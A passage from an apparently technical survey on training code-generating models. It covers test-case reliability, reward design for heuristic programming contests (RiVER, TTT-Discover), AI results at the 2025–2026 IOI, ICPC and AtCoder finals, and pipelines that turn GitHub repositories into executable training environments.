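| TACO | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

After training with TACO's tests, the model did slightly worse on a single attempt (pass@1) than it did without training. The differences in pass@1 are too small to mean much on 105 problems, but the gap in pass@10 is about eight problems.

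The variety of tests may matter more than their number. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) found that many tests in CodeContests+ resembled one another, which limited their value for training. The paper's own tests, about 200 per problem, are more varied and accept significantly fewer wrong programs.

### From 22,000 problems to 3,219

Ficek and colleagues drew their 22,000 problems from 16 families of contests spanning two decades and from online programming sites. For each year of each contest, an automated agent gathered the statements, time and memory limits, reference solutions and any official tests, then packaged each problem so that programs could run against it.

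The tests were checked by confirming that known correct solutions received the expected score and that known wrong ones failed. Running new programs written by gpt-oss-120b also revealed faults that the reference solutions might not, such as missing files or incompatible compilers. Only about 4,000 problems, or 18%, had tests reliable enough for reinforcement learning. SFT could use the larger collection because it needs no tests.

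They then removed problems whose tests consistently took more than 300 seconds when run one after another, leaving 3,219. Each training step produced 1,024 programs, so testing them at 300 seconds each would take 85 hours of processor time. This filter may have removed some problems with unusually thorough tests, since the large inputs that expose slow programs also take longer to run.

The team used 2,847 of the remaining problems for training and 372 as a validation set for choosing the final version of the model. They treated some subtasks as separate problems, so they kept all subtasks of the same original problem in the same set. Otherwise the model could have trained on one subtask and then been validated on a slightly harder version of it.

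### Duplicates and test problems

The same contest problem often appears in several collections. Duplicates give it extra weight in training, and a copy of a benchmark problem in the training data can inflate the benchmark score. He et al. looked for matching problem identifiers and overlapping sequences of words, and removed problems that appear in LiveCodeBench. Ficek et al. excluded all problems from the 2025 IOI, the 2025 ICPC World Finals and LiveCodeBench Pro, then searched the remaining problems for duplicates of the excluded ones.

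Searching for matching words can miss a problem that someone has retold with a different story. Sun and colleagues made such variants by using a language model to change a contest problem's setting while keeping the algorithm that solves it. A model trained on one version could have an advantage on another even though the two share little wording.

Testing on problems published after the training data was collected is safer. Zhu and colleagues trained on hard problems from the newest part of LiveCodeBench, so they also tested their model on later LeetCode and Codeforces contests. Ficek and colleagues needed no filtering for the 2026 IOI because their system attempted the problems during the contest, before the organisers released them publicly.

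## Heuristic contests with continuous scores

Some programming contests set problems with no known best answer, such as planning a short delivery route through many stops. Each entry gets a numerical score instead of a pass or fail. The organisers use a scorer, a program that checks whether an output obeys the rules and calculates how good it is. They don't need correct outputs to compare against, which avoids many of the faults that make pass-or-fail tests unreliable.

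### How the contests work

AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, holds its Heuristic Contest (AHC) 10 to 18 times a year, and each one draws about 1,000 people. In one contest, each entrant's program received a large set of deliveries on a grid, each with a pickup and a drop-off point. The program had to choose a fixed number of them and plan a route from the depot and back that reached every pickup before its drop-off. Shorter routes scored better, and the program had two seconds for each input.

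Finding the shortest route would take far too long, so contestants write heuristics, methods that find good answers without guaranteeing the best one. A common one is simulated annealing, which starts with any valid route and repeatedly tries a small change, such as swapping two stops. It keeps changes that shorten the route, and early on it also accepts some that lengthen it, so that it doesn't get stuck on a route that no small change can improve.

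Short contests last about four hours and long ones a week or two. Contestants can keep submitting better programs, and each submission gets a provisional score on 50 to 300 hidden inputs. They also receive a program that generates more inputs for their own testing. In long contests, the final score comes from a larger set of new inputs, so tuning a program to the provisional ones does not help.

*ALE-Bench*, by Imajuku, Horie and colleagues at Sakana AI and AtCoder (2025), turns 40 past contests into a benchmark. For each contest, it includes the problem statement, the scorer, a tool that draws the program's answers, and the human leaderboard. An AI system can test and revise its program until the contest's time runs out, then submits a final version. Its place on the leaderboard determines its "performance", a number usually between 0 and 3,500 that can be compared across contests.

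AtCoder also gives each contestant an overall rating, but Imajuku and colleagues advise against using it for AI systems. The rating rewards high finishes and barely penalizes poor ones, to encourage people to take risks. OpenAI's o4-mini, after four hours of revision per problem, earned a rating in the top 11.8% of contestants, but its average performance was in the top 22.3%. It reached a performance of 1,600 on 32.5% of the problems, while people with similar ratings did so 56.2% of the time.

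These 2025 scores are out of date, but they show how much revision helps. The same model averaged 841 when it stopped at its first working program and 1,520 after four hours, compared with a human average of 1,260. Sakana AI's own system, ALE-Agent, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write about 1,000 programs per problem, at a cost of about $100. On a subset of ten problems, it averaged 2,285 in short contests but only 1,474 in long ones. Imajuku and colleagues suggest that writing many programs is a bigger advantage in short contests, where people have time to try only a few ideas.

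Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that ALE-Agent also entered a live contest in May 2025, placing 21st among more than 1,000 people. It later won the 58th contest, AHC058, against 804 people. Sakana AI says the computation cost $1,300.

### Why raw scores make poor rewards

A continuous score looks like an ideal reward for reinforcement learning. Even when every program in a group would fail a pass-or-fail test, scores can separate a poor one from a worse one. Lin and colleagues put this in a formula. If a rollout receives the feedback z with probability p_z, the chance that all G rollouts in a group receive the same feedback is

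P(all the same) = Σ p_z^G

With a 5% pass rate and 16 rollouts, this is 44%. With ten equally likely scores, it is about one in a quadrillion.

However, the sizes of the scores can mislead. Suppose three programs run on two inputs, and higher scores are better.

| Program | Input 1 | Input 2 | Average score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 90 | 4,545 | 1.5 |
| B | 10,000 | 10 | 5,005 | 2.0 |
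| C | 8,500 | 80 | 4,290 | 2.5 |

B has the highest average score because it leads by 1,000 points on the first input, but A scores 90% as much as B on that input and nine times as much on the second. GRPO would give B an advantage of +1.32 and A an advantage of −0.23, so training would make programs like A less likely. The second input has almost no influence because its scores are small, a problem Lin and colleagues call scale dominance.

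Ranking the programs separately on each input puts A first, but it ignores the margins, so a tiny lead counts as much as a huge one. If a contest ranks entries by total score, B is the better entry, and a reward based on per-input ranks would wrongly favour A.

Another problem, frequency dominance, arises because GRPO gives a separate advantage to every rollout. If one program in a group of 16 scores 100, nine minor variations on a familiar method score 80, and six poor programs score 20, the best program gets an advantage of +1.36 and each variation gets +0.70. The nine variations' advantages add up to 6.29, over four times the best program's, so the update mostly reinforces the method that the model already uses.

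### RiVER: ranking programs on each input

Lin and colleagues designed RiVER (June 2026) to reduce both problems. It runs all G programs in a group on the same hidden inputs and ranks them separately on each one. A program with rank r on an input earns

- −1 if it crashes, runs out of time or gives an invalid answer
- +1 if it ranks first
- clip((G − 1 − r) / (G − 3), 0, 1) − 0.5 otherwise

The clip function keeps the fraction between 0 and 1. In a group of 16, second place earns +0.5, eighth place +0.04 and last place −0.5. A program's advantage is the average of these values over all inputs, without GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation. Tied programs each get the average of their ranks, so two programs tied for first both have rank 1.5 and earn +0.5 instead of +1. A model therefore gains less from writing the same winning program twice.

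In the group of 16 above, the winner now gets +1 and the nine variations average +0.19, for a total of +1.73. Their total is still larger than the winner's +1, but by much less than before.

Lin and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-8B and GLM-Z1-9B, on 12 heuristic contests held after those in ALE-Bench. They used several kinds of reward and ran every program on ten inputs. They tested the models on ALE-Bench and on problems with exact answers from two versions of LiveCodeBench and the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO). The exact-answer columns below give the average of the three exact-answer scores.

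| Reward | Qwen: ALE-Bench rating | Qwen: exact answers | GLM: ALE-Bench rating | GLM: exact answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 845 | 48.6% | 805 | 42.8% |
| Raw average score | 903 | 48.7% | 886 | 44.7% |
| 1 for the highest raw average, otherwise 0 | 926 | 48.4% | 915 | 45.0% |
| Scores normalised on each input | 935 | 48.2% | 929 | 44.7% |
| Ranks on each input, evenly spaced rewards | 960 | 48.5% | 931 | 43.9% |
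| RiVER | 987 | 51.0% | 962 | 46.2% |

Every reward improved the heuristic-contest rating, and RiVER improved it most. But RiVER moved the Qwen model only from the top 86.4% of contestants to the top 77.5%, and these ratings can overstate an AI system's ability.

The exact-answer results are more surprising, since the training included no problems with known answers. RiVER raised the Qwen model's average by 2.4 percentage points, while the other rewards changed it by less than half a point. The gap was smaller for the GLM model, where RiVER added 3.5 points and raw scores added 1.9. Training on raw scores can therefore also improve results on exact-answer problems, at least for a weaker model.

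Evenly spaced rewards left the Qwen model's average almost unchanged, so ranking alone did not produce these gains. The extra reward for first place seems to matter. Rewarding only the winner did not help the Qwen model either, but that experiment used raw averages to pick the winner, so it doesn't fully separate the effect of ranking from that of the extra reward. Lin and colleagues also did not train a comparison model on pass-or-fail problems. Their results show that training on heuristic contests can teach a model something general about programming, but not that it works better than training on ordinary contest problems.

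Training improved the methods the programs used. One training problem, for example, asks for points to be joined into groups at low cost. Before training, the best programs grouped points by their position in the input list, which has little to do with where they lie. After training on raw scores, the model grouped points by their distance from a fixed starting point. After training with RiVER, it repeatedly added the point closest to the group so far, which made the groups more compact and reduced the cost of connecting them.

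*AHD Agent* (Lv, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler reward, the program's improvement over an existing heuristic. Programs that crash or give invalid answers receive −1.5, and a response without usable code receives −2. Subtracting a baseline does not remove scale dominance. If C were the baseline in the three-program example, A would gain an average of 255 points and B 715. The approach still worked well on standard routing problems, where scores vary less. After about 15 test runs, a trained 4-billion-parameter model wrote delivery-routing heuristics whose routes were 21% longer than optimal. The best result from established search procedures with larger models was 27%, after 100 runs.

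### Training on the problem being solved

RiVER aims to produce a better model for future problems. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the one problem they wanted to solve in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*. Their method, TTT-Discover, keeps the best program the model writes during training. Nobody uses the trained model afterwards, so its average performance doesn't matter.

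Ordinary reinforcement learning is a poor fit for this goal because it maximises the average reward. It favours a model that reliably writes decent programs over one that usually fails but occasionally sets a record. TTT-Discover instead uses an entropic objective, which favours the highest rewards:

J = E_s [ log E_a [ exp(β · R(s, a)) ] ]

Here s is the earlier solution from which the model starts, a is its new attempt, R is the score and β controls how strongly the objective favours the top. Leaving aside a penalty for moving too far from the original model, the advantage of an attempt is

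A = exp(βR) / mean(exp(βR)) − 1

Suppose four programs score 1, 2, 3 and 4. The table compares their advantages under GRPO and under the entropic objective.

| Score | GRPO | Entropic, β = 1 | Entropic, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.34 | −0.87 | −1.00 |
| 2 | −0.45 | −0.65 | −0.99 |
| 3 | +0.45 | −0.05 | −0.81 |
| 4 | +1.34 | +1.58 | +2.80 |

GRPO reinforces the program that scored 3 because its score is above average. The entropic objective does not, and with β = 3 it reinforces almost only the best program. A large β makes early training unstable, while a small one gives almost no signal later, when improvements become tiny. TTT-Discover therefore adjusts β for each starting solution by limiting how far the weighting can shift the model's behaviour.

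The method also reuses earlier solutions, since a model that starts from nothing each time can get only so far in one attempt. It stores its programs and chooses which to improve next by the score

Q(s) + c · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s))

Q(s) is the best result so far from an attempt that started with program s, or the program's own score if the method has not built on s yet. P(s) is larger for programs that rank higher among those stored, n(s) counts how often the method has built on s or its descendants, T is the total number of such attempts, and c sets the weight of the second term. That term shrinks as n(s) grows, so the method can still select programs it has rarely built on. Q(s) uses the best result rather than the average because, again, the aim is to find one excellent solution.

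Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained only a small set of parameters added to gpt-oss-120b. Each of the 50 steps produced 512 rollouts in eight groups of 64, and the rollouts within each group shared a starting solution. A run of 25,600 rollouts cost about $500.

The experiments used two past AtCoder contests. In AHC039, the program draws a closed fishing net with horizontal and vertical edges to enclose as many target points and as few penalty points as possible. In AHC058, it schedules upgrades to maximise a factory's final output. Training used inputs from the public generator, and the best program was then submitted to AtCoder for scoring on the official private inputs.

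| System | AHC039 | AHC058 |
|---|---|---|
| Best human in the contest | 566,997 | 847,674,723 |
| 25,600 separate attempts by gpt-oss-120b | 554,171 | 772,429,752 |
| ALE-Agent | 550,647 | 848,373,282 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 558,026 | not tested |
| TTT-Discover | 567,062 | 848,414,228 |

TTT-Discover would have won both contests. On AHC039, its score was only 65 points, or about 0.01%, above the best human's, and it started from ALE-Agent's program, which would already have placed fifth. On AHC058, it started from scratch. Human contestants also had to finish within the contest, while TTT-Discover worked on the problems afterwards.

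### Searching with a frozen model

ALE-Agent and ShinkaEvolve also build on earlier programs, but they leave the model's parameters frozen and change only its prompts. ShinkaEvolve started AHC039 from the same program as TTT-Discover and reached second place, although it used more capable models. On AHC058, ALE-Agent came within 0.005% of TTT-Discover's score using Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Training thus let a weaker model match or beat search with stronger ones, but these comparisons don't show what training adds when both methods use the same model.

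Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested that on a different task, speeding up a GPU calculation used to predict protein structures. They removed parts of the method and recorded the running time, in microseconds, of the fastest program from each run.

| Training | With reuse of earlier programs | Without reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic objective, adjusted β | 1,203 | 5,274 |
| Entropic objective, fixed β | 1,484 | not tested |
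| Average reward | 1,986 | 5,329 |
| None (frozen model) | 2,061 | 5,352 |

Reuse made the largest difference, cutting the frozen model's time by more than half. Training without reuse achieved almost nothing, and training for the average reward added little even with reuse. Of the versions in the table, only the full method beat the best human program, which took 1,371. A version with the same training but a simpler rule for choosing which program to reuse also beat it, taking 1,329. The weaker versions might do better with more tuning, and another run could give different times.

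The benefit of training also varies by task. For removing noise from gene-activity data, search with a frozen gpt-oss-120b scored 0.70 and 0.71 on two datasets, while TTT-Discover scored 0.71 and 0.73 with the same number of rollouts.

When a system both searches and trains, a program's score may not be the best reward for it, because a mediocre program with an unusual idea can lead to a better one later. In *From Search to Signal*, Yuan, Zhou and Tang (2026) reward a program only if the search keeps it, and give more to programs that the search is likely to build on. They compared six methods, including a frozen model, on four optimisation problems with seven runs each, and their reward gave the best average result on three of the problems. However, its lead over a version of TTT-Discover's weighting could be due to chance, and the model trained with that weighting improved on the program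 it was given more often. This is only weak evidence that rewarding usefulness to the search is better than rewarding high scores.

TTT-Discover works only with continuous scores. On a pass-or-fail problem that the model never solves, the entropic objective has no best attempt to favour.

### The AtCoder World Tour Finals

AtCoder invites its strongest contestants to the World Tour Finals in Tokyo, which include a heuristic division. In 2025, contestants in that division had ten hours to solve a single problem and had to wait at least five minutes between submissions. AtCoder based the final ranking on new inputs, according to its *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025). OpenAI, which sponsored the event, entered a model that worked without human help under the same rules, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*.

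The model led for most of the contest but finished second to Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) reports scores of about 1.81 trillion points for Dębiak and 1.65 trillion for the model, a margin of 9.5%. The model beat the other 11 finalists.

The July 2026 final again had one problem, spread over two days with a break overnight. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) offered an extra 600,000 yen to anyone who won the contest and beat OpenAI's agent, but nobody did. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organisers had chosen a problem meant to suit humans, but OpenAI won by a wide margin. Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed how hard this was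 to predict.

A single contest problem is a small sample, especially since ALE-Bench found that AI systems perform much less consistently than people across problems. But the choice of problem and the longer contest should both have favoured the humans, so the win is less likely to have been luck.

The next day an OpenAI system also won the algorithm division, which sets problems with exact answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that an OpenAI researcher described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small program around it to use more test-time compute. It is unclear from that description whether OpenAI trained the model on heuristic contests or rewarded it with continuous scores.

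## Contest results of 2025 and 2026 against human competitors

OpenAI's specialised system finished in the middle of the field at the 2024 IOI. By August 2026, AI systems had outscored every human contestant at an ICPC World Finals, an AtCoder World Tour Finals and an IOI. None of these results counted in the official rankings.

| Date | Contest and system | Result | Status | Submissions and tools | Model |
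|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Codeforces, AlphaCode | Top 54.3% on average | Simulated entry in past contests | At most 10 per problem; ran example tests | Specialised |
| 2023 | Codeforces, AlphaCode 2 | Ahead of an estimated 85% | Simulated entry in past contests | At most 10 per problem; ran example tests | Specialised |
| 2024 | IOI, OpenAI's o1-ioi | 213 of 600 points, 49th percentile | Live, unranked | At most 50 per problem; ran code | Specialised |
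| 2025 | IOI, OpenAI | Sixth against 330 people | Online track, unranked | At most 50 per problem | General |
| September 2025 | ICPC World Finals, OpenAI | 12 of 12 problems; best team 11 | Live, unranked, official judge | 20 in total; ran code, no internet | General |
| September 2025 | ICPC World Finals, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10 of 12 problems; best team 11 | Live, remote, unranked | ICPC rules; ran code | General |
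| July 2026 | AtCoder algorithm division, OpenAI | 5 of 5 problems, 8,300 points; best human 4,300 | Live exhibition match | Several attempts at the hardest problems; no internet | General |
| August 2026 | IOI, Nvidia | 535.4 of 600 points; best human 498.27 | Live, unofficial, unsupervised | At most 50 per problem; ran code, no internet | Specialised |

### The 2025 contests

At the 2025 IOI, OpenAI's system had the same five-hour limit and 50-submission cap as the contestants. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025) reports that only five people scored higher. Several general reasoning models wrote the programs, including one that had just reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Another model and a simple heuristic chose which programs to submit.

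The ICPC World Finals followed in September in Baku, with 139 university teams. OpenAI's system received the problems in the same PDF as the students and submitted its programs to an official judge, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). OpenAI said that its first submission was correct on 11 of the 12 problems, in a statement quoted by the programmer and AI blogger Willison (2025). GPT-5 solved those 11. An experimental model chose which programs to submit for all 12 problems and solved the last and hardest one on the ninth submission.

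The penalty for the eight rejected submissions would not have changed OpenAI's place, because no team solved 12 problems. The winning team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11.

Lin and Cheng (2025) report in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that Google DeepMind's entry, which started ten minutes after the students, solved eight problems within 45 minutes and two more within three hours. Its total time was 677 minutes, which would have put it second. The University of Tokyo also solved ten problems, but its total time was 1,116 minutes, according to CPHOF, a website that records programming contest results.

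One of Gemini's ten was Problem C, which no university team solved. It describes a network of ducts that carries liquid to a set of reservoirs, and asks how far to open each duct so that all the reservoirs fill as quickly as possible. Ducts can be partly open, so there are infinitely many settings to consider. Gemini gave each reservoir a priority and used the minimax theorem, which in this case amounts to

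max_s minᵢ fᵢ(s) = min_w max_s Σ wᵢ fᵢ(s)

Here s is a setting of the ducts, fᵢ(s) is the speed at which reservoir i fills, and the priorities wᵢ add up to one. The left side is the original problem of making the slowest reservoir fill as fast as possible. The right side is easier to compute because, for fixed priorities, a standard method called dynamic programming finds the best setting.

Suppose one stream feeds two identical reservoirs, so the best split gives each half. With priorities of 0.7 and 0.3, the best score is 0.7, from sending everything to the first reservoir. With equal priorities, no split scores more than 0.5. No other priorities give a lower best score, and 0.5 is also the share each reservoir gets from the best split. Plotted against the priorities, the best score forms a bowl shape, so Gemini's program could find the minimum by repeatedly comparing two points and discarding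 the part of the range that could not contain it.

Human teams did solve the two problems that Gemini missed.

### The 2026 contests

OpenAI's models were not good enough to enter AtCoder's algorithm division in 2025, according to Understanding AI. In July 2026, an OpenAI system faced 12 human finalists in a seven-hour contest with five problems, A through E. It solved the first three fairly quickly but was still stuck on D and E after two hours, despite several attempts. It solved D after about three hours and E later. No human solved C or E.

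The system progressed slowly on problems D and E. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during the contest that these two were much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen, The Decoder reports. On earlier contests, the system had typically solved every problem within an hour. Przemysław Dębiak, the winner of the 2025 heuristic final, commented that AI used to either find a solution quickly or get nowhere, and that this is no longer true. On D and E, at least, the system made good use of several hours of work.

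The IOI took place in Tashkent in August 2026, with nearly 400 contestants. Xu Qiwen of China won with 498.27 points, according to Xinhua's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). Nvidia ran its large model, Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC, on the same problems during the contest. The model scored 535.4, 37 points more than Xu and 174 above the gold-medal threshold of 361.12. Ficek and colleagues believe no AI system had previously outscored the top human on an IOI problem set.

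Nvidia's appears to be the only live AI score published from the 2026 olympiad, although The Decoder had expected OpenAI to enter too. The ICPC has not yet held another World Finals. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* gave the dates of the next one as November 15–20, 2026, but the ICPC now lists April 4–9, 2027.

### What equal rules leave unequal

Nvidia's system followed the IOI's limits on time, internet access and submissions, including the maximum of one submission per minute. But the rules don't limit how many programs an entrant can write without submitting them. The system wrote 200 programs per problem in each of its first four rounds and 1,000 in the last, or 1,800 per problem. Human contestants have five hours for three problems, an average of 100 minutes each, so they would have to finish a program every 3.3 seconds to write as many.

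This took up to 760 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. If all of them had run throughout both five-hour sessions, they would have used 7,600 chip-hours. That is more than half the chip-hours Agentica needed to train DeepCoder on much older chips. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have not published comparable figures for their entries.

To produce programs faster within the time limit, Nvidia's team stored the model's parameters in a compressed 4-bit format and had the model predict several tokens at once. This raised each chip's output from 199 to 737 tokens per second, but lowered the model's single-attempt score on the 2025 IOI problems from 59.4% to 52.8%. Working faster but less accurately can be worthwhile for a system with 1,800 attempts and a way to choose among them, though a contestant who writes one program at a time would gain little from it.

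In the last round, the model wrote 50 programs that generate and check test inputs, and the system ran every candidate program on 100 valid inputs. Human competitors can also test their own programs, but they can't test a thousand of them. The model then wrote a scoring script based on the problem's subtasks, and the system submitted the ten candidates that the script ranked highest.

The ICPC's rules also affect human teams and AI systems differently. The three members of a university team share one computer, so only one can type at a time, whereas Gemini's entry used several agents, which each proposed solutions, ran code in terminals and then revised their work using all the agents' attempts.

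Ficek and colleagues describe their result as a comparison of systems under the same time and submission limits, but not with equal resources. It seems right to read all the recent results this way. They show that the systems can solve the problems in the time allowed, but provide little evidence of how efficiently they do it.

The evidence that the systems followed the rules is weaker than the evidence that their programs work, because judges can test the programs themselves, but claims about internet access or human help rest mainly on the companies' word. The ICPC confirmed that Gemini's submitted solutions were complete and accepted, but it did not validate the system, its processes or the underlying model. The IOI did not supervise Nvidia's run.

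Luck matters too, since each result comes from a single contest. After the olympiad, Nvidia ran its standard version of GenCorrect five times on the same problems. The scores averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. At least one of those runs would have lost to Xu, so Nvidia's win was likely but not certain. Companies also choose which contests to enter and may publicise good results more readily, so the table probably leaves out some weaker performances.

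### Specialised systems and general models

OpenAI's 2025 IOI entry used no model trained for the contest and a much simpler method than o1-ioi to choose its submissions, yet OpenAI rose from the 49th percentile to the 98th. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown suggested that within a year the model alone might do better than any scaffold his team could devise.

"General" here means that the company did not train the model for a particular contest, though the model may still have trained on contest-style problems. Lin and Cheng write that Gemini's reinforcement learning included some of the most difficult programming problems and let it learn from feedback on its results. OpenAI has published too little about its training to show how much contest material it included.

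Nvidia's score shows that specialisation can still greatly improve a weaker model's results. The 550-billion-parameter model scored 45.5% on the 2025 IOI problems in a single attempt before Nvidia specialised it for contests. After further SFT, and with GenCorrect and far more computation, it earned 89% of the points at the 2026 olympiad. It is less clear whether the final adjustments for that event helped, because the live score was 13.68 points above the average of the five later runs but well within their range.

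### Live contests and later runs

Many published scores come from running models on contests that have already ended, so contamination is possible. For example, Lin and Cheng report that a model similar to their 2025 entry also reached gold-medal level on the 2023 and 2024 World Finals. These results are weaker evidence than the live result from Baku, where the problems were new.

Ficek and colleagues removed test problems from their own training data, but this only partly prevents contamination. They started with models that Nvidia had already trained and used solutions generated by other companies' models, and all of these models could have been trained on the 2025 IOI problems. They also used the 2025 olympiad to choose the settings for their 2026 entry, so that entry's score on the 2025 problems is not an independent test of those settings.

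The live run suggests that contamination had not greatly inflated the earlier results. With standard GenCorrect, the large model averaged 502.0 points on the 2025 problems and 521.72 on the 2026 problems. The gold threshold fell from 438.3 to 361.12, which suggests that people found the 2026 problems harder. The comparison is rough because the two olympiads tested different skills and the model may have improved between measurements. The five runs on the 2026 problems took place after the contest, but a model trained before the problems appeared cannot have learned them.

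### The room left at the top

Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) is a leaderboard that compares general models on the 18 problems from the last three olympiads. Each model works in an isolated copy of the coding agent OpenCode. The model can compile programs and write its own tests, but has no internet access and cannot submit anything for feedback. The grader scores only the final program, so a model, unlike contestants and Nvidia's system, cannot collect points from different subtasks with different programs.

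On November 19, 2026, the leading models had these average scores.

| Model | Score | Cost per problem | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100.00% | $5.31 | 24 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.00% | $6.50 | 32 minutes |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.89% | $1.26 | 32 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.06% | $4.35 | 17 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.17% | $7.98 | 62 minutes |

Two models earned full marks on all three olympiads, including 2026, when the best human earned 83% of the points. Vals AI includes problems from several years to check for contamination. It reports that the models finished training before the 2026 problems came out, and that that year's set was the hardest for many of the models. Memorised solutions could have helped with the two older sets but don't explain a perfect score on the newest.

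These results also make Nvidia's hardware look less essential to beating human competitors. The live system generated roughly 150 million tokens per problem, assuming its programs were about as long as they had been on the 2025 problems, while GPT-6 Astra used fewer than one million. At GPT-6 Astra's average rate, a six-problem olympiad would cost about $39.

The benchmark can no longer rank the two leading models or measure further improvement in either, because both have perfect scores. It still separates weaker models. The median score among the 47 models on the leaderboard is 52.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a preview version from February 2026, scored 51.8%.

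## Turning repositories into executable training environments

A trainer can grade a contest program with a compiler and some test inputs, usually in a few seconds. Before grading a change to a repository, the trainer must get someone else's software running, often in a version several years old, along with its tests and the libraries it depends on. Researchers call a task packaged with all of this an environment.

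Setting up environments by hand is slow. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first public training collection that combined real issues with working environments. The collection has 2,438 Python tasks from 11 repositories. The team had found 64,689 candidate tasks in 358 repositories, but setting up environments for the 11 alone took about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 hours of processor time. Later teams used language models for most of this work.

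### Following one pull request

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev et al., 2025) collected 21,336 Python tasks automatically. One concerns scikit-rf, a library for radio-frequency engineering. To plot impedance, the library computes (1 + y) / (1 − y), which divides by zero when y is 1. The code should have shifted such values slightly before dividing, but it checked x for them instead of y. A user reported the bug in an issue and proposed a two-line fix.

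Turning the developers' fix into a task starts with linking it to the issue it resolves. Badertdinov and colleagues looked for merged pull requests whose title or description mentions resolving an issue. They skipped any that dealt with several issues, changed more than 15 files or did not change any tests. Rules like these exclude most pull requests on GitHub. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026), which covers 20 programming languages, started with 29.5 million pull requests. Of these, 8.6 million included tests, and only 805,598 of those were also linked to an issue.

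The issue and the tests can still disagree. In an example from *daVinci-Env* (2026), the issue asks for a check of a full commit hash (the long identifier of a saved version of the code), but only the first seven characters pass the test. The paper classifies the task as unsolvable.

The next step is to split the change into a fix and a set of tests, because the model must start from the old code without seeing either. SWE-rebench V2 treats files with "test" or "e2e" (end-to-end) in their names as tests. This method fails when developers write tests inside ordinary source files, as some languages allow, so the pipeline flags those tasks. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to make the split instead.

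Installation failures eliminate far more tasks. Python projects have no universal installation method, and new versions of a library can break old code. For the original SWE-rebench, a language model read files such as the project's README, wrote an installation recipe and revised the recipe if installation failed. This produced a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of repositories.

For the second version, the team used an agent that could run commands and react to the results. They compared the two approaches on 103 repositories that already had working instructions written by people. With the same language model, the fixed procedure succeeded 12.1% of the time on one attempt and 15.7% within ten, while the best agent reached 27.1% and 62.7%. To save compute, the team made only one attempt per repository in the full run, and about 20% succeeded. Common causes of failure were an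 incompatible compiler or language version, missing system libraries, and packages that required a private login. Sometimes the agent stopped too early, leaving a setup that looked plausible but was incomplete.

Reusing earlier successes also helps. KwaiKAT's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes AutoBuilder, which gives its agent templates for common build systems and a searchable library of recipes that worked before. These raised the share of successful builds from 16.5% to 57.2%, and AutoBuilder produced over 100,000 environments in 12 languages. The figures are not comparable with those for SWE-rebench because the repositories and the definition of success differ.

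Once the software runs, the task needs a verifier, usually a script that runs the tests and reads the results. The simplest kind relies on the exit code, a number that every command returns when it finishes, with zero meaning success. But a command can return zero without running the intended tests. AutoBuilder therefore reads the testing tool's report, and accepts an environment only if it finds more than 90% of the expected tests and repeated runs give the same results.

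The pipeline then runs the verifier before and after the developers' fix, as SWE-bench did. In the scikit-rf case, a suitable test would compute the impedance at y = 1. Of the 583,809 candidates that reached the installation stage in SWE-rebench V2, 41,349 (7%) installed correctly and had at least one fail-to-pass test.

This check can also give wrong results. In a compiled language such as C++, the second run tests the old program unless the script rebuilds it first. Some tests pass or fail at random. Badertdinov and colleagues ran each task three times and dropped 970 whose results changed. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, always ran the tests in the same order, because one test can leave behind files or settings that affect the next.

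The last step saves everything as a Docker image, from which a computer can start any number of identical, isolated containers. The image must not include the solution, but a repository's history can contain later versions of the code, where an agent could find the developers' fix with one command. Zhao and colleagues therefore delete all history after the task's starting point.

Saving the image protects the task from later changes to the libraries, but the 32,079 environments in SWE-rebench V2 occupy 26.4 tebibytes. Testing the candidates took about 26,400 hours of computing, while the language model calls used for installation cost only about $1,900. Projects that need several connected services or an external database do not fit this design, so the collection contains few tasks from large distributed systems.

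### Commits and inserted bugs

Requiring an issue, a fix and a test excludes most real changes. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) dropped the issue and test requirements by starting from commits, the changes saved in a repository's history. If a commit had no suitable test, a language model wrote one. A model also wrote the task description from the code change, a method they call back-translation. Descriptions based on the change alone were too generic, so the model was also given the failing tests and their output, much as a human bug report might include an error message. Starting from commits produced over 2.5 times as many tasks as relying on GitHub issues.

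A task description written after the fix can reveal the solution. SWE-rebench V2 includes over 120,000 additional tasks with descriptions that a model wrote from pull requests. A language model reviewed 509 descriptions produced this way and found some leaked detail in 23% and the explicit solution in 2.4%.

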